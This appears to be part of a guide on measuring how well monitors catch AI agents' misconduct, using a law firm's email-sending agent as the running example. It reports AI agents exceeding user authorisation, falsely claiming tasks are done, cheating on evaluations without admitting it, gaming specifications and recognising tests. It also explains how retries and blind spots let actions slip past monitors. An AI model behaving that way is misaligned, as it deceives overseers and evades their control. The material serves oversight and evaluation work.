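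The test set contains seeded leaks to measure misses and ordinary emails to measure false alarms. For the document agent, the leaks might include a lease sent to the wrong tenant, the wrong file sent to the right tenant, a confidential paragraph pasted into the body of a message, and a correct file with another client's details on a late page. Each type needs its own group of cases. It also helps to include a harmless version of each leak, such as the same lease sent to the right tenant. A monitor that holds every email containing bank details would catch the leaked lease but also hold the harmless version.

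The ordinary emails can be a random sample from the firm's log. The reviewer only has to read and label the ones the monitor flags, because a few unnoticed leaks among 10,000 passed emails would barely change the false alarm rate.

The tester should write down the correct verdict for each case before running the monitor, and withhold some cases from the engineers who tune it.

### Replaying recorded sessions

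A firm that stores the monitor's exact inputs can also replay old sessions. The tester submits each recorded input to the frozen monitor and compares the new verdict with the correct one. Nobody has to run the agent, so no email leaves the firm. OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face incident was a test of this kind.

Replaying a recorded session, even a complete one, reliably tests a new monitor only up to the first verdict that differs from the old monitor's. Suppose the old monitor passed an email at step 12 and the new one holds it. In a live session, the agent would have learned of the hold and perhaps rewritten the email. In the recording the email went through, so the new monitor's verdicts on later steps are about a session that would not have happened. The tester needs a live run in a test environment to see what would follow the hold.

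### Why the same email can get two verdicts

Unlike a fixed rule, a language model can give different verdicts on the same email, because it picks each token at random from a set of likely candidates. The firm can set the model to always pick the most likely token, which removes most of the variation. Small numerical differences in the provider's computations may still occasionally change a verdict.

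Suppose the monitor catches a certain leak in 70% of runs. A single run would suggest a catch rate of either 100% or 0%, so five or ten runs give a better estimate. The tester should report the average across those runs, because in daily use the monitor normally scores each email once. Counting the leak as caught if any run caught it would make the monitor look much better than it is.

The variation also matters if the agent can try again. If the same email has a 30% chance of passing each time, it has a 97% chance of getting through at least once in ten attempts. Anthropic's harness stops the agent after three consecutive blocks or 20 in total. Under the three-block limit, this email would still get through 66% of the time.

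Running the monitor five times on each of 60 leaks gives 300 verdicts but still tests only 60 cases. The verdicts don't show whether the monitor would catch a kind of leak that the tester left out.

Chance can also affect a detector's score. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a detector of failed agent runs that scored 0.850 in one training run, the highest score on the benchmark's leaderboard, but averaged lower across 20 training runs from different random starting points. They recommend reporting the average over many starts.

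Reviewers should also distinguish rerunning the scoring from rerunning the language model. Zhao reran part of CatchBench with every software version fixed and reproduced the output byte for byte. The rerun used stored answers from the model, so it confirms the score calculation but doesn't show that the model would give the same answers again.

### Miss rate, false alarm rate, precision and F1

After the run, the tester sorts the cases into four counts. True positives (TP) are bad actions the monitor flagged, and false negatives (FN) are bad actions it passed. False positives (FP) are harmless actions it flagged, and true negatives (TN) are harmless actions it passed. Then

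miss rate = FN / (TP + FN)

false alarm rate = FP / (FP + TN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 1 − miss rate

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision is the share of alerts that are real. F1 combines precision and recall into one number that is closer to the lower of the two. Suppose a test contains 400 leaks and 1,000 harmless emails, and the monitor misses 20 leaks and flags 12 harmless emails. The miss rate is 5%, the false alarm rate is 1.2%, precision is 380/392, or 97%, and F1 is 0.96.

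The tester also has to define what counts as one case. *DreamGuard* (2026) treats each session as one case and counts it as flagged if the monitor flags any step. This makes false alarms more common. A monitor that wrongly flags 1.2% of harmless actions would flag about 21% of harmless 20-action sessions, if its errors were independent. It also makes misses rarer, because flagging any step of a bad session counts as a catch, even if that step was harmless or came after the leak. A firm that wants to stop individual emails should therefore treat each email as a case.

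Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is less useful than the miss rate, the share of real failures the monitor doesn't report. *AutoRAS* (2026) compared language-model monitors with human labels on 100 recorded runs, each labeled for nine types of failure, and reported accuracies between 94.9% and 96.6%. If only 50 of the 900 labels marked a failure, a monitor that never reported one would be 94.4% accurate. Without the miss rate, a reader can't tell how much better these monitors were than one that never reports a failure.

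### Base rates

The monitor in the example above had a precision of 97% because more than a quarter of the test emails were leaks. Leaks are much rarer in practice. Suppose a larger firm's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are bad, and the monitor has the same error rates as in the test.

| | Bad actions | Harmless actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9.5 | 1,200 | about 1,209 |
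| Passed | 0.5 | 98,790 | about 98,791 |
| Total | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |

The staff receive about 1,200 alerts a day, and fewer than 1% of them are real. F1 falls from 0.96 to about 0.016, although the monitor has not changed. At two minutes per alert, the review takes 40 hours a day, so the firm would need at least five people who do nothing else. Each would see about two real leaks a day among some 240 alerts and might well start releasing everything.

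For half the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.0095%, or one harmless action in 10,500. Catching all ten bad actions instead of 9.5 would hardly help. A monitor that never flagged anything would be correct on about 99.99% of actions, compared with 98.8% for this one, which is another reason to ignore accuracy.

Unlike precision and F1, the miss rate and false alarm rate don't depend on how common leaks are, as long as the kinds of leaks and harmless emails stay the same. A test report should therefore give these two rates, and the firm can use them with its own traffic to work out the expected number of alerts.

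The monitor can still be useful with low precision because it reduces 100,000 actions to 1,200, and a second, slower check can reduce them again. This design is common, but the second check will miss some of the leaks that the first one flagged, so the tester has to measure the two together.

### How many cases a claim needs

Suppose a monitor catches every leak in a test. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of catching n leaks in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The reviewer looks for the value of p at which this chance is only 5%, and can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is no higher:

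(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

The bound is about 1% for 300 cases and about 6% for the 48 attacks that Aegis blocked. A monitor that misses one attack in 20 would still get a perfect score on 48 cases about 9% of the time.

To keep the bound at 1%, the reviewer needs about 473 cases if the monitor misses one and 628 if it misses two. A firm should plan for these extra cases, because even a monitor with a true miss rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of catching all 300 leaks in a 300-leak test.

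The bound applies to the mix of leaks in the test. If the 300 cases are split evenly among five types of leak, a perfect score on the 60 cases of each type bounds that type's miss rate at only about 5%. To claim a 1% bound for every type, the tester needs 300 cases of each, or 1,500 in total.

The formula also holds only if the cases are independent draws from the leaks the claim is about. Three hundred versions of one email with the names changed are closer to one case than to three hundred. If real leaks differ from the invented ones, no number of invented leaks can establish how the monitor handles real ones.

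A monitor that misses 20 of 400 test leaks has a miss rate of 5% on that test set. Claiming that it misses at most 5% of similar leaks would require more evidence, because the 95% upper bound on that rate is about 7%.

False alarms are easier to measure because harmless emails are plentiful. But a firm that needs to show a false-alarm rate below 0.01%, as in the base-rate example, would have to run about 30,000 harmless emails through the monitor without an alarm.

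### Two tests of language-model monitors

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors on 3,010 cases. Half the cases contain misbehaviour, and each of these has a benign counterpart for the same task. The tasks cover question answering, coding and reasoning, so many of the cases are single responses rather than agent sessions. The misbehaviour falls into three groups: plain violations of safety rules or permissions, answers swayed by a hint or a user's opinion, and specification gaming (exploiting a loophole in the task instead of doing it).

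Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%. Models with lower miss rates tended to have higher false alarm rates (the correlation was −0.54), so part of the difference comes from how readily each model raises an alarm. The models caught plain violations most often and often missed answers swayed by hints. When the researchers asked the monitors to quote evidence for each alarm, the monitors missed fewer plain violations but raised many more false alarms, so changing one sentence in a monitor's instructions can change both rates substantially.

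Anthropic's test of its Claude Code monitor is closer to the document agent's situation, because the monitor reads an agent's transcript and evaluates the next action. It is given the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's other text or the tool results. A quick first stage gives a yes or no, and a second stage reasons at more length about any action the first stage flags.

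| | False alarms on 10,000 real tool calls | Misses on 52 real overeager actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is an attempt to help that goes beyond what the user authorised, such as deleting remote branches after a vague request to tidy up. If 10 of 100,000 daily actions were bad, the first stage alone would raise about 8,500 alerts. Both stages together would raise about 400 and catch eight of the ten, so about 2% of the alerts would flag bad actions.

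Anthropic calls the 17% the honest number and deserves credit for publishing it. But with only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases also come from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the set leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic used the same set to tune the first stage and to choose what the monitor reads, which probably makes the result somewhat better than it would be on new cases.

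A later stress test of the same monitor gave very different results. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, researchers built 128 scenarios from four routine tasks, such as cancelling a job or restarting a service. They varied how specific the request was, how much damage a mistake could do and how risky the action was. The agent took 253 actions. The monitor let through 115 of the 142 bad ones (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 harmless ones (20%).

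Only 160 of the 253 actions reached the language model. It missed 70% of the bad actions among them, or 64. Another 51 bad actions were missed because they never reached the model, so improving its judgement would not have caught them. The rest of the gap between 17% and 81% probably comes from the scenarios, which were meant to be difficult, and from the labels. Claude Opus labelled the actions, with people checking its work, and Anthropic's employees may have used a different standard for what counts as bad. Neither figure predicts a particular firm's miss rate, which depends on how often its own staff give vague instructions.

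Both tests are more useful when the tester reads the errors. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. *StepGuard* (2026) sorts the 268 misses and 307 false alarms of its own monitor by cause. In about 20% of the misses, the monitor failed to detect malicious intent. Misunderstood tools, errors about authorisation or privacy, and risks that built up over several steps each accounted for 17.5%. In 26% of the false alarms, the agent had met something suspicious and handled it safely. These percentages show engineers where to start, but they are not error rates, because a type of case can account for a large share of the misses simply by being common in the test.

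### CatchBench and the trouble with pooled scores

A monitor may do badly on a test because its method is weak or because the record contains too little evidence. CatchBench, by Zhao and colleagues, sorts its tests by the evidence available at three moments so that reviewers don't confuse these two causes. Before a run, only the agent's configuration exists, and an auditor can ask whether it grants more permissions than the task needs. During a run, the auditor has a growing part of the record and can ask whether the run is about to fail. Afterwards, the auditor has the whole record and can ask whether the run failed, at which step and why. CatchBench never ranks methods from different moments against each other.

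The benchmark contains 1,187 configurations and 1,162 recorded runs. On 126 failed runs, the best of eleven language models correctly identified the step that caused the failure 45% of the time, compared with 12% for random guessing. Repeated runs of the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45% and 50%. Even with a complete record, a reviewer relying on a leading model would therefore examine the wrong step about half the time.

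The test on configurations uses five rules from published security guidance to flag the permissions an agent doesn't need. Applied together, the rules had a pooled F1 of 0.654, which masks large differences between sources. The table compares their results for each source with those of a language model and of flagging everything.

| Source | What makes a permission "unnecessary" | Flag everything | Five rules | Language model |
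|---|---|---|---|---|
| crewai | Two other models agree that it is | 0.388 | 0.448 | 0.518 |
| n8n | Two other models agree that it is | 0.154 | 0.411 | 0.362 |
| mcp | Two other models agree that it is | 0.654 | 0.644 | 0.744 |
| injecagent | It belongs to the attacker's tools | 0.750 | 0.961 | 0.990 |
| sweagent | The agent didn't use it in one recorded run | 0.574 | 0.570 | 0.467 |
| synthetic | The researchers added it | 0.763 | 0.842 | 0.972 |
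| All sources | Mixed | 0.601 | 0.654 | 0.695 |

Flagging every permission as unnecessary, without looking at the configurations, gives an F1 score of 0.601 overall. Recall is 1, and precision is the share of permissions that are unnecessary, which is 43%. If that share is q, F1 is 2q/(1 + q). On injecagent q is 60%, so F1 is 0.75, and on n8n q is only about 8%, so F1 is 0.15. A score of 0.57 would therefore be impressive on n8n, but on sweagent flagging everything is enough to reach it.

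The five rules score 0.053 higher than this baseline overall, but 0.26 higher on n8n and 0.21 higher on injecagent. Because their lead varies this much between sources, 0.654 doesn't predict how they would do on a seventh source.

Large configurations also weigh most heavily in the pooled score. According to the documentation published with CatchBench's software, one tool server has 622 permissions and accounts for 337 of the 2,893 unnecessary ones. This server is one of five configurations missing from the language model's results because the software discarded the model's whole reply if any permission name in it didn't match the list. On the 1,182 configurations with results from both methods, the rules score 0.648 instead of 0.654.

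A suitable trivial baseline for the email monitor would hold every email with an attachment. The firm should also break down the miss rate by type of leak and state how it counted replies that the software couldn't read.

### How a test can mislead

**Unrealistic cases.** The monitor may do well on a test because of how someone assembled the cases. The rule that reads only the order of the permissions is perfect on injecagent because the researchers' software always listed the legitimate tool first there, but it scores only 0.446 on crewai and 0.106 on n8n. A firm could make the same mistake by writing all its seeded leaks in one afternoon, so that they share a greeting or a date. Before trusting a good result, the tester should check whether a rule that reads only an email's length, time or format does just as well.

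Run length caused a subtler problem in CatchBench's early-warning test. On a set of coding tasks, a method that examines how an agent's steps depend on one another scored 0.74 when given the first quarter of each run. The score is the chance that the method ranks a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one, so guessing would score 0.5. But a model that used only the size of the run scored 0.79, because failed runs in this set tend to be shorter. Nobody could use that model on a live run, because finding the first quarter requires knowing the run's total length in advance.

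**Labels from another model.** Human labelling is slow, so testers often ask a language model for the right answers. In CatchBench, two models labelled 661 of the 1,187 configurations, and a permission counted as unnecessary only if both said so. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect. If either model took the test, its recall would be 1, because it had already flagged every permission on the answer list. Zhao and colleagues therefore scored a third model. This reduces the circularity but may not remove it, since models from different companies can make the same mistakes.

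Users' decisions to approve or reject an action are not much better as labels. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users reject only 3% of requests for permission to act, but 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. Users probably approve many of the permission requests by reflex. If the firm used released emails as harmless test cases, a monitor would lose points for catching a leak among them.

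The best labels come from checking what an action actually did. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' claims that a task was done with the actual state of the test environment in more than 11,000 runs. Language models that read the transcripts were poor at spotting false claims. With the same number of alerts for people to review, simple classifiers based on word frequencies found four to eight times as many false claims as the best language model. If another language model had supplied the labels, it might have accepted the same false claims, and this weakness could have gone unnoticed. For the document agent, the mail gateway can show whether an email went to the wrong address, but someone still has to judge whether a paragraph was confidential.

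**Cases that are too easy.** Anthropic's monitor missed 5.7% of the synthetic attempts to send data out but 17% of the real overeager actions. The two sets contain different kinds of misconduct, so the comparison isn't exact, but a firm that had run only the synthetic test would have been too optimistic. *OSGuard* (2026), which tests monitors of agents that operate a computer, shows a similar pattern. On actions from a standard benchmark, all the monitors did fairly well, and one made no errors. On runs to which the researchers had added risks, the best average F1 over three labels (allowed, unrelated and unsafe) was 0.48. In November 2026, the UK AI Security Institute also reported that a monitor's measured miss rate rose sharply with harder test cases.

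Careful labelling tends to make test cases easier. Yang and colleagues kept an example of specification gaming only if two experts agreed on the label and a clear benign twin existed. Without these criteria, nobody could say whether the monitor was right, but they also removed the ambiguous cases that a monitor is most likely to get wrong. A firm can add its own past incidents and near misses to the test, and report the disputed cases separately instead of dropping them.

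### Retesting after changes

A test result applies to the version tested. If the firm changes only the threshold, it can recalculate the error rates from the stored scores. If it changes the monitor's model, instructions or input, it has to run the cases again.

The tester should run both versions on the same cases and look at the cases where they disagree. Suppose the old version missed 12 of 400 leaks and the new one misses 20, so both are within a 5% limit. The new version catches two leaks that the old one missed, but misses ten that the old one caught. If the versions were equally good, each of these 12 disagreements would be equally likely to favor either version, and a split of 10 to 2 or worse, in either direction, would occur only about 4% of the time. This calculation is called McNemar's test. The result suggests that the change made the monitor worse, even though the monitor still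 meets its target.

When verdicts vary between runs, the tester also needs to know how often the old version's verdicts change on the same case. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), which compares settings for Claude Code on 45 tasks, handles this well. The researchers ran the current release three times as a control before trying anything else. A release one year older solved 34 tasks, within one task of the control runs, and McNemar's test found no clear difference (p = 0.62). But with 45 tasks, the old release's plausible success rate ranges from 61% to 86%, so the comparison could have missed a fairly large difference.

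Every retest should cover all types of leak, including those the engineers weren't trying to fix. When Yang and colleagues trained a small monitor on examples of insecure code, its miss rate on that type fell from 59% to zero, but its miss rate on specification gaming in code rose to 86%. When the monitor was trained on examples from the whole collection instead, it still missed 70% of specification gaming, compared with 49% before any training.

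A provider may update the rented model behind the monitor without notice. The firm can detect the effect by running a few dozen fixed cases every day and comparing the scores with their usual range.

The firm also has to retest when it changes the agent, even if the monitor stays the same. A new model may word its emails differently, split a task into more steps or make mistakes that the old one never made. Replaying old sessions would show only how the monitor handles the old agent. The tester should record new sessions with the new agent, take ordinary emails from them, and build new leaks in its style. The same applies when the firm gives the agent another tool, because a monitor that has scored only emails has no measured miss rate for file uploads.

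## Reading the monitor's verdicts and the agent's written reasoning

Error rates describe how a monitor performs over many emails. A reviewer examining a single email also has to interpret the monitor's output, which may be only a number or may include a written explanation. The agent's written reasoning may also be on file. Both the explanation and the reasoning can sound convincing and still be wrong about why something happened.

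### What a verdict should contain

A reviewer can't tell from a score of 0.86 what the monitor flagged or how much of the email it read. Some monitors return more detail, such as OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents, which according to IT Brief UK gives the interactions it reviews a category and a severity level. Severity describes how much harm the behaviour could do, not how likely it is that the behaviour occurred. A small chance that an email leaks a client's bank details may deserve attention sooner than a definite breach of the firm's house style.

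A fuller verdict on the lease email with the 34-page attachment might look like this (the values are invented):

| Part | Sample value | How a reviewer can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.86 | Compare it with outcomes for other emails with similar scores |
| Rule applied | Policy M-1, clause 4: no client's bank details go to anyone else | Read the clause in the version in force |
| Evidence | Attachment, page 12, lines 8–10 | Open the page |
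| Uncertainty | Scores between 0.79 and 0.90 in five runs | Run the monitor again |
| Material not read | Attachment, pages 21–34 | Compare the stored input with the delivered file |
| Verdict | Hold | Apply the threshold |

The score is a probability only if the firm has calibrated it, so that about 86% of the emails scoring 0.86 are leaks. Calibration depends on how common leaks are. Suppose the firm calibrated its monitor on a test set in which half the emails were leaks. A score of 0.86 then corresponds to odds of about 6 to 1 that an email in that set is a leak. If only one live email in 10,000 is a leak, the odds are about 10,000 times lower, and the same score means a chance of about 0.06%, or one in 1,600. The firm should therefore state what mix of emails it used for calibration.

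If the monitor names the rule it applied, a reviewer can compare the verdict with the policy's text. The cited evidence is even easier to check, because software can search the stored input for the passage. If the passage isn't there, the explanation is false, whatever the score. Asking for quotations can change a monitor's error rates, so the firm should test the monitor in the output format it uses in practice.

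In the example, the five runs gave scores of 0.79, 0.84, 0.86, 0.88 and 0.90. With a threshold of 0.80, the email would have been sent in one of the five runs. Running the monitor five times on every email is expensive, so a firm could do it only for scores near the threshold. Repeated runs measure only random variation, so they can miss a monitor's misunderstanding of a rule, which can produce the same wrong answer all five times.

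The monitor also needs a way to abstain. If the first 20 pages of an attachment are harmless and the monitor never received the other 14, readers may take a score of 0.12 to mean that the whole file is safe. A verdict of "Cannot judge, pages 21–34 missing" would be more accurate. Auditors return "undecidable" for the same reason when a record is missing.

Abstentions make error rates easier to manipulate. Suppose a test contains 400 leaks, of which the monitor flags 340, passes 10 and abstains on 50. The firm could report a miss rate of 10 in 350, or 2.9%, by counting only the emails the monitor judged. If the harness sends an email whenever the monitor abstains, 60 of the 400 leaks get out, which is 15%. If the harness holds those emails, only 2.5% get out, but the staff have more to review. The firm should report how often the monitor abstains and what the harness does with those emails.

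### Testing whether the stated reason is the real one

Suppose the monitor holds back an email to a solicitor, and its stated reason is that page 12 contains another tenant's bank details. The solicitor's unfamiliar address may have raised the score instead, and the bank details may only be a plausible explanation.

A reviewer who can call the monitor directly can find out by changing the cited evidence and rerunning the monitor. The table shows idealised results for two possible causes.

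| Version of the email | Holds in 10 runs if the bank details are the cause | Holds in 10 runs if the address is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 10 |
| Bank details replaced with the right tenant's | 0 | 10 |
| Address replaced with a familiar one | 10 | 0 |
| Both replaced | 0 | 0 |

Replacing the passage is better than deleting it, since a conspicuous gap might itself change the score. The reviewer should also make a control edit to a passage of similar length that the monitor didn't cite. It helps to look at scores as well as verdicts, because an edit that lowers the score from 0.97 to 0.83 has an effect even if the email is still held.

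An unchanged verdict doesn't prove the explanation was false. If the monitor would hold the email for either the bank details or the address, replacing only one of them doesn't change the verdict, although both are real reasons. The reviewer can detect this by replacing both and then restoring each one separately.

One email is little evidence about the monitor's explanations in general, so the reviewer could repeat the test on 100 held emails. If replacing the cited passage changes the verdict in 70 of them, and the control edit changes it in five, the explanations usually cite something that affected the verdict. The reviewer would need to run the fuller test on the other 30, because in each case either the monitor had another reason that was enough to hold the email or its explanation was false.

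The actual reason for a verdict may not justify it. The monitor may have held the email because of the bank details on page 12, but these might belong to the solicitor's own client, who is entitled to them. Editing the email shows what influenced the monitor, but someone still has to compare the facts with the policy to judge whether holding it was right.

### How a probe turns activations into a score

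A probe gives no written reason at all. It takes a list of activations a₁ to aₙ from one layer of the model, multiplies each by a fixed weight, adds the results together with a constant called the bias, and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1:

z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

s = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The second formula is the sigmoid function. It gives 0.5 when z is 0 and approaches 1 as z grows and 0 as z falls. Engineers choose the weights and the bias by recording the model's activations on labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive statements, and fitting the values that best separate the two groups.

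A real layer has thousands of activations, but three are enough for an example. Suppose the activations are 1.2, −0.4 and 0.6, the weights are 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5, and the bias is −1.0. Then

z = (2.0 × 1.2) + (−1.0 × −0.4) + (0.5 × 0.6) − 1.0 = 2.4 + 0.4 + 0.3 − 1.0 = 2.1

and s is about 0.89. If the threshold is 0.8, the firm holds the email. With a bias of −2.0, z would be 1.1 and s about 0.75, so the same activations would let the email through. A score of 0.89 therefore means little to someone who doesn't know the bias and the threshold.

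How the developer combines scores matters just as much. A probe usually gives a score for each token, and an email may have 400 tokens. If five score 0.95 and the rest score 0.05, the highest score is 0.95 but the average is only 0.06. Taking the highest score catches a brief leak in a long email, but it also lets one odd token raise an alarm.

A developer that reports a probe's score should disclose the model version, the layer and tokens the probe reads, how scores are combined, and the threshold. It should also describe the training examples and how people labelled them. A probe trained on deceptive statements about tenancies might respond to tenancies as much as to deception, which a reviewer can test with honest emails about tenancies. Error rates on new kinds of cases are the most useful disclosure, and a reviewer can use them even if the developer keeps the weights secret.

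Results on one set of cases may not carry over to another. The LessWrong post *Rogue AI agents* describes experiments at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which probes for deception performed well, while a monitor that read only text did worse as the tasks got harder. In later experiments with larger models and harder tasks, the probes' performance also declined. According to the institute's report *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor and colleagues, simple probes are starting to be used in production, but more advanced methods of reading a model's internals are not mature enough for most safety-critical work.

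### Late verdicts and anchored reviewers

An accurate verdict helps only if someone can act on it in time and judge the case independently. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) examines these conditions for AI agents that write a laboratory's own code. The team includes researchers from the University of Oxford and the AI risk management nonprofit SaferAI. They modeled a generic laboratory from public documents and applied three methods of hazard analysis, which has been used for decades in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They used one method to look for responsibilities that the published rules leave unassigned, another to look for ways a control can fail, and the third to look for ways ordinary work can weaken controls when nothing has failed.

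The third method highlighted a problem with reviewing code that an agent submits with its own explanation of what the code does and why. A human reviewer who reads the explanation before or alongside the code tends to confirm the stated intention instead of judging the code afresh. Carlucci and colleagues argue that this would affect even careful reviewers with plenty of time. The same could happen at the firm if Okafor opens a held email and first reads the agent's note that the recipient is the tenant's new solicitor. The obvious next step would be to look for signs that the note is true.

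A simple remedy is to show Okafor the email, the rule and the monitor's pointer first, and reveal the agent's note only after Okafor has recorded a provisional decision. To measure how much the note affects decisions, the firm could put 200 seeded leaks in the review queue, attach the agent's note to a random half, and compare how many of each half the staff release. Carlucci and colleagues have not measured this, so the size of the effect is unknown.

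A language model monitor might be anchored in the same way. Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code receives the agent's tool calls but not its other text, which removes this risk but also any evidence in that text. A firm could score each email with and without the agent's text and examine the cases where the scores differ.

Timing is a separate problem. According to the analysis, Anthropic and OpenAI both said they monitor their internal coding agents after a session ends.

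| | OpenAI, March 2026 | Anthropic, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | A leading reasoning model covers about 99.9% of internal coding traffic | Two automated layers review a sample of activity |
| Timing | Review about 30 minutes after the session | After the session |
| Human review | About 1,000 moderate-severity escalations over five months | About 30 summaries a week |

Carlucci and colleagues take these figures from the companies' own publications. A small team could probably handle OpenAI's six or seven escalations a day. But a harmful action in the first minute of an eight-hour session could go unreviewed for more than eight hours, and coworkers might merge the agent's code before the monitor's score arrives. For the document agent, monitoring after the session couldn't stop a leak, though it could still help the firm warn the client. OpenAI has since changed its design, as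 its October post shows, so the March figures don't describe its current system.

The monitor can also become outdated when a laboratory installs a new model, because the agent's behaviour changes immediately while the monitor's thresholds and instructions are still set for the old model. The risk is greatest if employees get the new model before the laboratory has finished testing it. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use of a new model as an agent. Such a review may catch a badly behaved model, but the laboratory still has to measure how well its existing monitors work on the new model's sessions.

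Other changes happen slowly. Staff grant exceptions to permissions, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave review requirements unchanged as the volume of code grows. Each decision may be sensible, but because they all respond to the same pressures, they all reduce the margin of safety. The agent's code and tests also accumulate in the codebase, and reviewers come to regard them as normal. If the agent consistently misses a kind of problem, the tests it wrote may miss it too.

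Carlucci and colleagues also found that public documents name someone who can approve temporary deployment before an audit is complete, but no one with the authority to pause, restrict or reroute a model. Someone inside each company may well have that authority, but an outsider can't tell who would act on an urgent verdict.

The analysis identifies plausible hazards but doesn't show that they have occurred. It relies on descriptions of how people are supposed to work, and its third method assumes that nobody, including the agent, is trying to defeat the controls. The researchers used language models to suggest some of the scenarios, and say that other analysts might produce a different list. Checking the list would require operating data such as the time from alert to intervention, the volume of code per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions.

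The companies' own accounts also have gaps. Anthropic stated that it had not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations catch misaligned behaviour. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), it also clarified that its red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to defeat a system, had covered only one key component of its monitoring.

### The case for reading an agent's reasoning

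In July 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* argued that reasoning in human language gives overseers an unusual opportunity to look for an intention to misbehave as well as the misbehaviour itself. Its many co-authors came from competing laboratories, government and universities, so the paper is a good guide to the field's views at the time.

A language model can do only a limited amount of computation before it writes each token. To solve a long problem, it usually has to write down intermediate results and read them back, as a person does with pencil and paper. This text has to contain information the model needs, and a monitor can read it too. Models also write out reasoning for easy tasks that don't require it, but further training could change this habit.

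Reasoning text can show what the action alone does not. Suppose the document agent emails the lease for Flat 4 to the tenant of Flat 7. The email looks the same whether the agent confused the two tenants or noticed the mismatch and sent it anyway to finish the task. If the reasoning text mentions the mismatch, a reviewer has good evidence that the agent noticed it, and a monitor reading that text could have held the email before it was sent.

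The paper recommended this kind of monitoring only alongside other methods, and later tests have shown how large its gaps can be. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) describes AISI's tests of five leading models, with 475 runs each. All five cheated by breaking the rules of a task or going outside its limits. Often their reasoning text didn't discuss the cheating, and some models wrote very little about the step AISI had flagged. In other cases the model considered in writing whether an action would be cheating and took it anyway, and a monitor can use that kind of text.

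### How researchers measure monitorability

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* turns the question of how informative reasoning text is into a measurement, using three types of test.

**Intervention tests** change the agent's input, such as by adding a hint, and check whether its answer changes. The monitor then has to determine from the agent's reasoning whether the hint affected the answer. This resembles the test of a monitor's stated reasons, but it is applied to the agent.

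**Process tests** use problems with only a few known routes to the answer. The monitor has to identify which one the agent took.

**Outcome-property tests** use tasks whose result shows whether the agent did a specific thing, such as completing a secret harmful side task. The monitor has to reach the same conclusion. These tests are closest to a firm's real concerns, but the labels can be wrong when the result is hard to interpret.

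The metric, called g-mean², is the share of positive cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because it clears nothing, and one that flags cases at random scores at most 0.25. Like the miss rate and false alarm rate, the metric doesn't depend on how common the bad cases are.

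Monitors that read reasoning text did better than monitors that read only actions, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. The leading models of the time were mostly but not perfectly monitorable. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, did not noticeably reduce monitorability in the training runs OpenAI examined.

Some of the results suggest things a developer can do. A smaller model that reasons at greater length can match a larger model that reasons briefly, and its reasoning is easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power overall. Giving a weak monitor more time to think also helps, especially when it can read the agent's reasoning. So does asking the agent follow-up questions and giving the monitor the reasoning behind the answers. (How far to trust the answers themselves is a separate matter.)

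A monitorability score describes a particular agent, monitor and set of tasks. A worse monitor would lower the score even if the agent's reasoning stayed equally informative, so a comparison between two agents should use the same monitor. METR treats monitors' performance as a guide to what makes an agent easy or hard to monitor and how much monitoring it needs.

The firm can run a small version of this test on its seeded leaks by having the monitor score each one with and without the reasoning text. Suppose the monitor misses 8% of leaks with the text and 30% without it. If a new model's reasoning became uninformative, the miss rate could rise towards 30%, so the firm shouldn't rely on the 8% after changing models.

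### Evidence that monitorability is declining

Taylor and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, nonprofits and universities for *Loss of Oversight*, published in May 2026. The report examines five sources of information about AI systems and identifies more than twenty ways these sources could become less useful.

| Source | What it offers now | How it could fall short |
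|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Exposes actions that are plainly harmful | Models recognise tests and behave differently in them |
| Reasoning text | The most informative source for monitors | New designs may reason without readable text |
| Internal activations | Simple probes, some already in use | Better methods may not mature in time |
| Memory | Stored text that people can read | Future systems may store memories as numbers or keep changing their weights |
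| Honesty training | Models that volunteer their misconduct | Honesty learned in training may not carry over to real use |

The paper's main conclusion is that current oversight will probably get worse unless developers intervene. This forecast draws on interviews, existing research and the team's own analysis. The experts disagreed about parts of it, including whether models that reason without text will become dominant.

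Seven months later, AISI published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which reports measurements of several of these properties from tests of new models before release. The researchers conclude that many of the properties are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

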